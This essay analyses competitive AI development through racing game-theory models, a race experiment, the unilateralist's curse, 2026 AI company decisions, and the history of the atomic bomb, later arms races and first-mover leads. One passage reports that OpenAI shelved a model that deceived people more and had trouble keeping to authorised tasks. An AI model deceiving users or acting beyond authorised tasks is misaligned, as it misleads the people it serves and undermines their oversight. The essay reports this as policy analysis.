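In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under the common rule that would suit the companies best, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6 per cent. The risk from racing is 53 per cent with two companies and 81 per cent with four. Gan again took the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and set κ to 7.5 to match that assumption, not a measurement. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the common rule still lowers it to about 4 per cent, but competition explains less than half of the difference.

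### Whether greater danger slows the race

One might expect rivals to slow down once the danger becomes obvious. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they may not. The reasoning resembles Bostrom's about a country whose rivals will build a harmful technology anyway. In a simplified version, let p be the chance that a launch ends in disaster, D the cost of the disaster, W the value of winning and L the value of seeing a rival win. If the rival is about to launch anyway, with the same risk, a company can expect:

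if it launches first: (1 − p) × W − p × D

if it lets the rival launch: (1 − p) × L − p × D

The harm from a disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, however large it is. The company gains (1 − p) × (W − L) by going first. A warning, such as a smaller accident that convinces everybody of the danger, would not stop the race by itself.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, considers what happens if the rival is willing to stop. The company then compares launching with nobody launching, which counts as 0. It prefers to stop if p, the probability of disaster, is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent.

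Below the threshold, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Above it, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint can then last without enforcement if each side can be sure the other will hold back.

L, the harm to a company from losing the race, doesn't appear in the threshold, but it affects how sure the company needs to be that its rival will stop. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster is worth −9 and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. If L is 1, the company should stop if it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to stop too. If L is 5, it needs to be 71 per cent sure. People who describe a rival's victory as a calamity therefore make restraint harder, even when both sides would prefer it. A commenter on the post added that someone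 who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing may value winning very highly, which raises the threshold.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction of a firm's top speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. The firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, they pace themselves, advancing no faster than safety knowledge when they are level. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last.

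Suppose advancing together at top speed raises both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety advances half as fast. If the firms are level with each other and with safety, both would gain from pacing when racing carries a constant risk above (1 − 0.5) × 10, or 5 per cent a year. Whether they do so also depends on how much either could gain by pulling ahead. Greater danger can slow this race because each firm reacts to the other. A firm that pauses can expect its rival to want to avoid disaster too, whereas the rival in the cancellation argument launches regardless.

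Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that hides its latest system can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so breaking an understanding becomes more tempting. This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that ignorance is safest, but the teams in his model choose only once and cannot respond to a rival's restraint. AI companies choose repeatedly, so the later result about secrecy is probably the better guide for them.

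### A race game with real players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of online volunteers played two companies in such a race. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave them a larger immediate payment. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the game lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. The winner then risked losing everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

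Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions. They expected safer play when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction.

The scoring may help explain the first failure. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win. If the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that move carries a risk of only 10 per cent and gives an expected score of about 99 points, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout and sharing the prize. If the maximum is 60 per cent, the expected score is about 103. The two groups therefore had almost the same incentive to play Unsafe. The researchers later added the group with a 10 per cent maximum, which behaved differently from the other two. However, the paper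 reports more Unsafe play at the higher risks in one place and less in another.

The researchers then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 players for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players copied each other, with the odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubling after a rival's Unsafe move. The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just played Safe, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (p = 0.113). In the kind of analysis they had originally registered, even the effect of the rival's last move fell slightly short of significance (p = 0.057).

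Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these patterns don't establish cause, because earlier rounds influence both players. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment also doesn't test what people do when the harm falls on everybody. It is still some evidence that unsafe choices spread from one competitor to another. In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), leading AI models played the same game and followed more extreme policies than people did.

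### The unilateralist's curse

Groups can take too many risks even if they aren't competing and want only what is best for everyone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered cases in which any one of several groups can act alone. Each group judges whether an act would do more good than harm, but some misjudge it. The act happens if even one group is optimistic enough to go ahead, so it happens too often.

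Suppose an act is harmful and each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If p is that chance and N is the number of groups, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each group independently has a 10 per cent chance of taking a risk, the chance that at least one takes it is 41 per cent with five groups (1 − 0.9^5) and 88 per cent with twenty, even though no group is more reckless in the second case.

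The introduction of rabbits to Australia is a real example. Many people could have released them in the mid-nineteenth century, but hardly anyone did. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought in a dozen or two from England, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants ruined huge areas of farmland.

The percentages hold only if the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same evidence and experts, they tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance that somebody acts stays closer to 10 per cent. Leading AI companies read much of the same research, so adding another company probably increases the danger less than the formula predicts.

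Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Groups can share their evidence, although they may still disagree afterwards. Each group can also remember that its decision matters only if all the others have held back, which suggests that its own estimate is too high. In their example, a typical error is one unit. With two groups, each should act only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 units, and with four, only if it estimates more than 1 unit. Alternatively, the groups can let one member decide for all. Even choosing the tallest person would remove the bias towards acting, though it wouldn't improve that person's judgement.

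The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one group can block something. A treaty that every country has to ratify can fail because one of them wrongly thinks it is harmful. A pause in AI research that required every company's consent would have the same weakness.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another post on LessWrong, objects that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that many who defied it did great good, such as Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. The post quotes *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), which concedes that it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have had good results in the past. Commenters replied that new technologies can have irreversible effects. That is a good reply for a dangerous AI or an engineered virus, but it gives no reason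 to silence a scientist with an unpopular theory, which others can test and reject.

The right remedy also depends on why a group is taking the risk. Sharing evidence may persuade a group that has made an honest mistake about the danger, but it will do much less to stop a company that understands the danger and wants the rewards of being first.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

Competitors often argue that holding back is futile because someone else will act anyway, the same objection that scientists raise against funding cuts. The unilateralist's curse gives a rough way to check this excuse. If each of five groups has an independent 10 per cent chance of acting, and one of them holds back, there is a 66 per cent chance that none of the other four will act, so the excuse would usually be wrong. With twenty groups, the chance that none of the others will act is only 14 per cent, and the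 excuse would usually be right.

Gan tested whether the excuse holds for an AI company. In his main scenario, one of three companies slows to the pace that a common rule would set. The other two respond by cutting research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That fall is about 27 per cent of the reduction that would follow if all three slowed down. If the excuse were entirely true, the chance of catastrophe would have stayed at 75 per cent.

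Most of this improvement comes from the assumption that each company creates a third of the danger. The risk would fall to about 61 per cent even if the rivals didn't respond. If most of the danger came from whichever company finished first, one company's restraint would reduce the risk less.

Whether rivals would slow down is also uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to if a company can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, the response to a small act of restraint depends on how much the main prize is worth. With three companies, rivals slow down if it is worth more than three times what each company would earn without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

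The excuse is most persuasive when a careful company makes it, though every company can believe that it is the careful one. In Armstrong's model the danger depends on the winner's caution, so a careful team that drops out may let a careless one win. But a company that joins a race to make it safer also adds a competitor. With e = 1, μ = 1 and no knowledge of skill, a third team lowers everyone's caution from 0.5 to 0.33 and raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. The newcomer would have to be careful enough, and win often enough, to offset that increase.

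Sometimes the feared rival is far from succeeding. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb's development if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safety measures, whatever its rivals did, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. By 24 November, the organisers counted more than a thousand signatories.

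Fudenberg and Koh report that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. Gan cites Amodei for the objection that a company that slows down alone may lose its commercial lead to a rival.

The racing models would predict that a company drops a solo promise while supporting a joint one. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. But supporting a rule that doesn't yet exist requires very little of a company, so Amodei's call is weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up. Some critics also suspect that government rules would mainly protect the leading firms' profits. If Gan's figures are even roughly right, abandoning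 a solo pause also gives up a large benefit, about a quarter of what a joint pause would achieve.

On 29 September, Anthropic and OpenAI joined Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan estimated that if such audits led every company to raise safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent, but the companies would use some of the extra safety to race faster. With the same safety work and a shared speed limit, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

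OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month, a decision that counts against the simplest account of racing. It had planned to release the model in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks they had authorised. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

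A possible explanation is that OpenAI would have suffered much of this harm itself. Customers who catch a model deceiving them blame the company that sold it. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, making companies liable for the damage they cause weakens the incentive to race. Shelving a product also costs less than stopping research, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In Gan's model, the danger builds up while a company develops its systems, whether or not the public can use them.

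On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may slow down or hold back. Saying that it may slow down is a weaker commitment than the one Anthropic dropped in February, because it leaves the company free to race if its rivals do.

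## What the atomic bomb and other weapons show

In 1939 the physicists who studied uranium had to decide whether to publish their results, whether to trust colleagues abroad, and whether to help build a weapon before somebody else did. Many of their letters survive, so the atomic bomb is a good case for testing claims about timing, secrecy, races and first movers. But it is only one case, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore give more weight to how people reasoned at each step than to the final result.

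### The discovery of fission

Physicists caused fission, the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus into two large pieces, more than four years before they recognized it, as Pearson (2015) describes in *On the belated discovery of fission*. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons, the uncharged particles in nuclei, at one element after another. In many cases the nucleus absorbed the neutron and turned into the next heavier element. Fermi hoped to make a new element this way from uranium, the heaviest one known. He got a confusing mixture of radioactive products, showed that one of them was neither uranium nor any of the elements just below it, and concluded that it must be heavier. In fact he had split the uranium nucleus. Physicists believed that a neutron could not knock anything larger than a helium nucleus out of an atom, so they did not look for larger pieces.

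Several people came close to discovering fission earlier. The German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out in 1934 that Fermi had not ruled out the nucleus breaking into large parts, but he ignored her. One of his experiments could have revealed the fragments, but the foil he had wrapped around the uranium to block other radiation stopped them too. In 1936 the Berlin chemist Fritz Strassmann thought he had found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, and his colleague Lise Meitner told him to throw the result away. In December 1938, Strassmann and Otto Hahn proved that the barium was there. Meitner, who had by then fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the explanation over Christmas. Frisch confirmed it within weeks, using an experiment that Pearson says would have been no harder in 1935.

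War broke out nine months after the discovery of fission. Two members of Fermi's group later suggested that somebody could have discovered it as early as 1935, and Pearson considers what might have followed. The war might have gone nuclear sooner. Fear of the bomb might have prevented the war, which could have left the Nazis in power, or it might have brought the war forward as each side tried to destroy the other's laboratories. All of this is conjecture, and some of the possibilities conflict, but they all depend on fission coming earlier relative to the war. If physics and politics had both run four years ahead, fission would still have arrived just before the war.

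A much later discovery of fission is harder to imagine. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, wrote after the war that if the Germans had kept fission secret, one of his colleagues would have found it within weeks. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, quotes him and agrees that somebody else would probably have found it soon.

The date of the bomb was much less settled. By early 1941 the American government's uranium committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. A British committee thought building one would be much easier, and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to make sure the Americans understood this. Wellerstein thinks that without that push the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

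A later bomb might have arrived in peacetime, perhaps after Stalin's death in March 1953, when a treaty might have been easier to reach. But a slower American programme might also have let the Soviet Union build the bomb first. Slow Boring's *The tragedy of the Manhattan Project* guesses that without the war, commercial reactors would have come later but ended up in wider use. Nobody can test these ideas. The record does support the claim that a few officials and scientists could move the date of the bomb by years, although by 1939 none of them could have held back the discovery behind it for long.

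### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about such a weapon since 1933. He had realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, each of those could do the same to another atom, creating a chain reaction of enormous power. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. His colleagues in Britain suspected that he wanted the patent for money. They also thought the reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the methods he then had in mind.

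Fission made the reaction plausible, provided that each splitting uranium atom released enough neutrons. Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened next in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work, suggesting that it might be wise to stop publishing. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on a policy. Two days later Fermi, who had fled Italy for New York, wrote to Joliot about his work on uranium and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French team published the news that fission releases neutrons. Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing and had asked their journal to hold back their papers.

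Szilard and his friends then sent Joliot's team a detailed plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, so that the submission date secured their credit for a discovery, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, as did the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, despite his doubts. The editor of the main American physics journal was ready to help. Joliot replied in early April that he would publish.

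The official American account of 1945, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributed Joliot's refusal to a single letter that an American journal had published before everyone joined the plan. Weart found more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others published first, he might lose the money he needed to develop nuclear power, which he expected long before any bomb. He had also seen American press reports suggesting that the secret was already out. One wrongly credited a Washington group with making his discovery first, when it had found only a harmless side effect.

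On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It led scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, and may have led some in the Soviet Union to do the same. The outcome fits the unilateralist's curse well, since nearly everyone else was willing to wait and one group's decision to publish was enough to make the result public. But Joliot was not simply reckless, because a bomb as physicists then conceived it, made from tons of ordinary uranium, would not have worked.

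Secrecy succeeded a year later. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor, which could produce plutonium for bombs. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague at Columbia University persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and tried to use heavy water, which they never had enough of. Around the time of his request to Fermi, Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to withhold a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though its author didn't realise it.

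That June the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to the editors of American journals, and within a few weeks his committee was vetting every American paper on fission. The government had declined to do this itself. Editors were willing to cooperate by then because German troops were overrunning France. Breit also needed only American journals to cooperate, because scientists in France, Britain and Germany had already stopped publishing when the war began.

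Lawrence was probably right that Germany would have gained nothing by hiding fission, because other laboratories were about to find it. The carbon result was worth hiding because the measurement was difficult and a rival could get it wrong. How much hiding it affected the war is uncertain. Even with carbon, Germany would have needed a huge industrial effort to make a bomb, and in 1942 its leaders decided against one.

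### A race against a rival that had stopped

Fear of Germany drove the early American and British work on the bomb. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, and in June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton wrote that German bombs might fall on the United States in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence to support this, and assumed that the Germans were as capable as the Americans and had started earlier. That same month, the Germans decided that a bomb would cost too much and take too long. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, sped up just as Germany gave up on building its own, and in its peak year it cost about 0.4 per cent of American national income.

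Allied leaders learned only slowly that Germany was not close to having a bomb. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought in January 1944 that the evidence was still too indirect to rely on. In November 1944 an Allied mission searching captured laboratories concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, and by the spring of 1945 this was certain. Caution made sense for some of that time, because overlooking a real German bomb project would have been far worse than responding to one that didn't exist. But the same reasoning can justify continuing a project for years because of a danger that nobody has confirmed.

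Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory, left when he learned that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his later memoir, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Intelligence officers had accused him of spying. He easily disproved their evidence, but they still insisted that he tell no one why he was leaving, so his colleagues had no chance to discuss his reasons.

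Rotblat was apparently the only scientist to resign over this. From conversations before and after he left, he gathered why others had stayed even though Germany had been their main reason for joining. Most often they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right, and planned to join the debate about using the bomb after the test. Some had accepted that it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat wrote that these were the scientists with a social conscience, and that most of the others were content to let somebody else decide. He was recalling this forty years later and had reason to think well of his own choice. Even so, almost none of the motives he lists depended on a rival. In the racing models, teams cut corners because someone else might win, so they should relax once the competition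 disappears, but the work at Los Alamos continued after its competition had disappeared.

The Manhattan Project had lacked a serious rival, but its success prompted the Soviet Union to become one. The Soviet Union had devoted few resources to its own bomb during the war. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme and told his scientists that the balance of power had been broken.

### Four years of monopoly

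The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. If being first with a powerful weapon brings dominance, it should have done so then. The Department of Energy published the size of the American stockpile in 1993:

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
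| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |

For most of its monopoly, the United States had few atomic bombs, and they were hard to use. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet targets, according to the study *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. A team of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and in mid-1948 all the teams together could prepare only two a day, so preparing the 50 bombs the United States had that year would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late in 1948, he ordered a practice attack, and no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 runs missed by more than three kilometres.

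*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that killing people with the wartime atomic bombs cost about as much as killing them with ordinary firebombing, once the cost of the Manhattan Project is included. Atomic bombing became roughly ten times cheaper than firebombing only by about 1950, when the United States had more than a hundred bombs and had just lost its monopoly.

The Soviet army had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month. In March 1949 the Western powers could have opposed it with about ten. American planners thought that Soviet troops could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some said two. If war came, they expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry slowly from a distance, and then raise a large army to win the war, much as they had in World War II.

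The monopoly still had some effect. Soviet leaders gave way over Japan, Iran and the Turkish Straits when the Americans objected. In June 1948 they cut the road, rail and river routes to the western half of Berlin, but they let Allied aircraft fly in supplies and did not jam the radars that guided them. The following year they gave up the blockade without getting what they wanted. The same study attributes this caution partly to the bomb, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed it during the crisis. They had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the last one. The bomb also did not stop them from starting the blockade, and James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had already found in 1945 that it was not helping him in negotiations.

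### The Baruch Plan

The United States also conditionally offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a group led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The agency would spread the plants among several countries so that none would gain a large advantage if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

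The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and private companies would keep much of the mining and refining. The Soviet Union would first have to let inspectors survey its uranium, while the Americans gave up very little in the early stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn what it wanted and then withdraw. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of a treaty, so the Americans would have to disarm before they could be sure nobody else was building a bomb.

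Both plans were meant to lead to a world without national bombs. They differed in which government would have to take a risk first, and neither trusted the other enough to do it. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the talks faced so many obstacles that removing any one would not have saved them. By mid-1946, they write, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

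In 1944 Bohr urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before anyone had one. Forethought similarly argues that countries will agree to share a technology more readily while they don't know who will get it first. But by 1944 the Americans thought they would probably be first, so they had less incentive to share. Nobody knows whether Stalin, whose spies were already reporting on the project, would have trusted such an offer.

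### Why the lead did not become dominance

Some people wanted to use America's nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons, argued in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. According to the historian Gentile, support for preventive war, attacking an enemy before it becomes dangerous, was also widespread among American planners. It went against a strong American ideal of never striking first, so leaders who favoured it tended to speak guardedly. In 1950 the general in charge of the Air War College lost his post after publicly calling for it.

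Historians have suggested several reasons why the United States never tried it. The simplest is that it had too few bombs. That is convincing for 1946 or 1947, when a dozen bombs could not have defeated a country the size of the Soviet Union. It explains less about 1952, when the United States had 841 bombs and the Soviet Union had far fewer, but by then the Soviet Union could have responded to an attack by bombing American allies.

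Soviet land power explains more, because it lasted. If the United States had attacked, it would probably have lost the part of the world it most wanted to protect, at least for a time, and a larger stockpile did not quickly change that. American intelligence was also too poor to give the air force detailed information about Soviet targets, and a government that doesn't know where its rival is building a bomb can't be sure of stopping it. The Soviet test surprised most American planners, although two government science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that another country might catch up within four years.

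Moral restraint is the hardest of these to measure. President Truman said he prayed that he would never have to use the bomb again, but that he would if necessary. In September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use it in a war, and the war plans depended on the bomb. His scruples seem to have applied much more to starting a war than to how the United States would fight one. They may still have mattered a great deal, since another government with the same bombs might not have had them.

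These explanations reinforce each other, and we can't separate them with only one case. The monopoly fell far short of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, but it might have become one if it had lasted another ten years, with thousands of bombs and better aircraft. Stalin thought so too, remarking after the Soviet test that if his scientists had been a year or eighteen months later, the Americans might have used the bomb on the Soviet Union.

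Truman responded to that test by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb, which gets most of its energy from joining light atoms and can be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Several of his scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, had opposed it. Zaidi and Dafoe date the first American test to November 1952 and the Soviet one to November 1955, a gap of three years, compared with four for the original bomb. The practical lead may have been smaller, because the Soviet Union tested a cruder weapon that used some of the same reactions in August 1953. The first American device was also the size of a building, while the Soviet Union dropped its 1955 bomb from an aircraft. The United States did not drop a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft until 1956. The arms race continued, and the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 weapons in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists'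 *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

### Battleships, warheads and satellites

Being first can also destroy an advantage the first mover already has. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten heavy guns, where most earlier ones had four, and turbines that made it faster than any of them. It made every older battleship look obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. If only the new type counts, a navy with forty old battleships and one new one leads a navy with twenty old ones by a single ship.

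Germany started building similar ships in 1907 and had its first in service in 1909, almost three years after *Dreadnought*. By 1914 Britain still led in the new type by about three to two, but only after an expensive building race. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed for the ship, could reasonably argue that if the old fleet was going to lose its value anyway, Britain was better off being first. That argument is often weak, but in this case Japan had begun a similar battleship a few months before *Dreadnought*, and the United States was designing one.

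The United States was the first to deploy missiles with multiple warheads, but it came to worry about the Soviet version. From 1970 it fitted missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, mainly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. Two years later the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. This removed much of the reason for the new weapon, but it was already in service. The Soviet Union followed about five years after the Americans, with bigger missiles. The largest could carry ten warheads, compared with three on the main American land-based missile.

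When every missile carried one warhead, an attacker had to use at least one missile for each enemy missile it destroyed, so striking first gained little. With ten warheads, one missile could destroy several enemy missiles. The Soviet Union eventually had 308 missiles of its largest type, which could carry about 3,000 warheads, or nearly three for each American land-based missile. By the late 1970s, many American strategists feared such a surprise attack. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser when the first multiple-warhead missiles entered service, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about a world in which both sides had them. An earlier agreement to ban them would have served the United States better than a five-year lead.

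Reconnaissance satellites turned out better. Arms treaties had repeatedly failed over inspection, because the Soviet Union regarded foreign inspectors as spies. In 1955 it rejected an American proposal that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air. In August 1960 an American satellite sent back its first film of the Soviet Union, and soon each side could photograph the other without permission. American intelligence had predicted in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but in 1961 analysts concluded that it had four, when the United States had about forty. Here too, the United States had been racing a rival that was hardly competing. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* draws on this history to argue that officials should examine claims of an arms race coolly before responding to them.

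By 1972 both countries had satellites good enough to count each other's missile silos, and they signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* credits these talks with preparing the way for larger cuts later. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, and the 1972 agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides could add more.

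The satellites arrived in time to make a treaty possible, as supporters of protective technology would hope, but governments had built them for spying. The photographs that let a country check compliance with a treaty could also help it aim its missiles.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The history of mistaken races is probably the part most relevant to AI. Developers and governments that cannot see each other's work may again assume the worst, as Compton did, and keep racing after the reason to hurry is gone. Experts also have the most influence early. In 1939 Szilard could reach nearly everyone who mattered with a few letters and cables, but by 1945 generals and presidents were making the decisions.

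AI is far more commercial than nuclear technology was in its early decades, when governments paid for it and there was no profitable business in atomic bombs for Baruch's agency to close down. Zaidi and Dafoe noted in 2021 that private companies were doing most of the work on AI and would probably continue whatever governments did. AI was already in use in many industries. An agency that took over every dangerous AI system would also take over products that people use every day, so its opponents would include customers and shareholders as well as defence ministries.

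AI is also easier to copy than the bomb was. Soviet spies stole detailed plans of the American bomb, but the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, which took years. Somebody who steals the weights of an AI model has the finished system, so a lead in AI is easier to lose suddenly. Chips may partly fill the role of uranium and plutonium, but they are harder to track because they are ordinary commercial goods with many harmless uses.

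AI may also have no equivalent of a test explosion. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test, and within weeks Truman announced that the American monopoly was over. Hiroshima had already shown everyone what the weapon did. AI improves through many releases and internal versions, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect its accident risks to be harder to recognise because they depend more on theory. A developer might not know whether it was ahead or by how much, and governments might never see a single event that convinces them all at once to negotiate.

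Finally, a bomb does not help anyone design the next bomb. The 170 weapons in the American stockpile in 1949 did not speed up American physicists or slow down Soviet ones, so the Soviet Union could catch up at its own pace. If AI systems can do AI research, however, the developer with the best system may improve faster than the rest, and its lead could grow over a period as long as the one in which the Soviet Union closed the gap. Extra weapons also added little once both sides had enough to retaliate after any attack, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

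## How long technological leads last

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Commercial leads are often about as short. In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied 16 kinds of product introduced after the Second World War and found that the first company to sell each one typically had the largest market share for only about five years. Most products matter far less than the atomic bomb, but there are enough of them for economists to compare many leads and study what makes some last.

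### What creates a lead and what wears it away

Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery described three sources of advantage in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), and later added a fourth. The first company to sell a cheap DNA printer, for example, may know things its rivals don't, because it keeps its methods secret or its engineers get better with every printer they build. It may buy up a scarce input, such as a chemical that every printer needs. Its customers may stay because they have trained their staff on its software. The fourth source is what economists call a network effect. If laboratories share designs in the company's file format, each new customer makes the printer more useful to the others.

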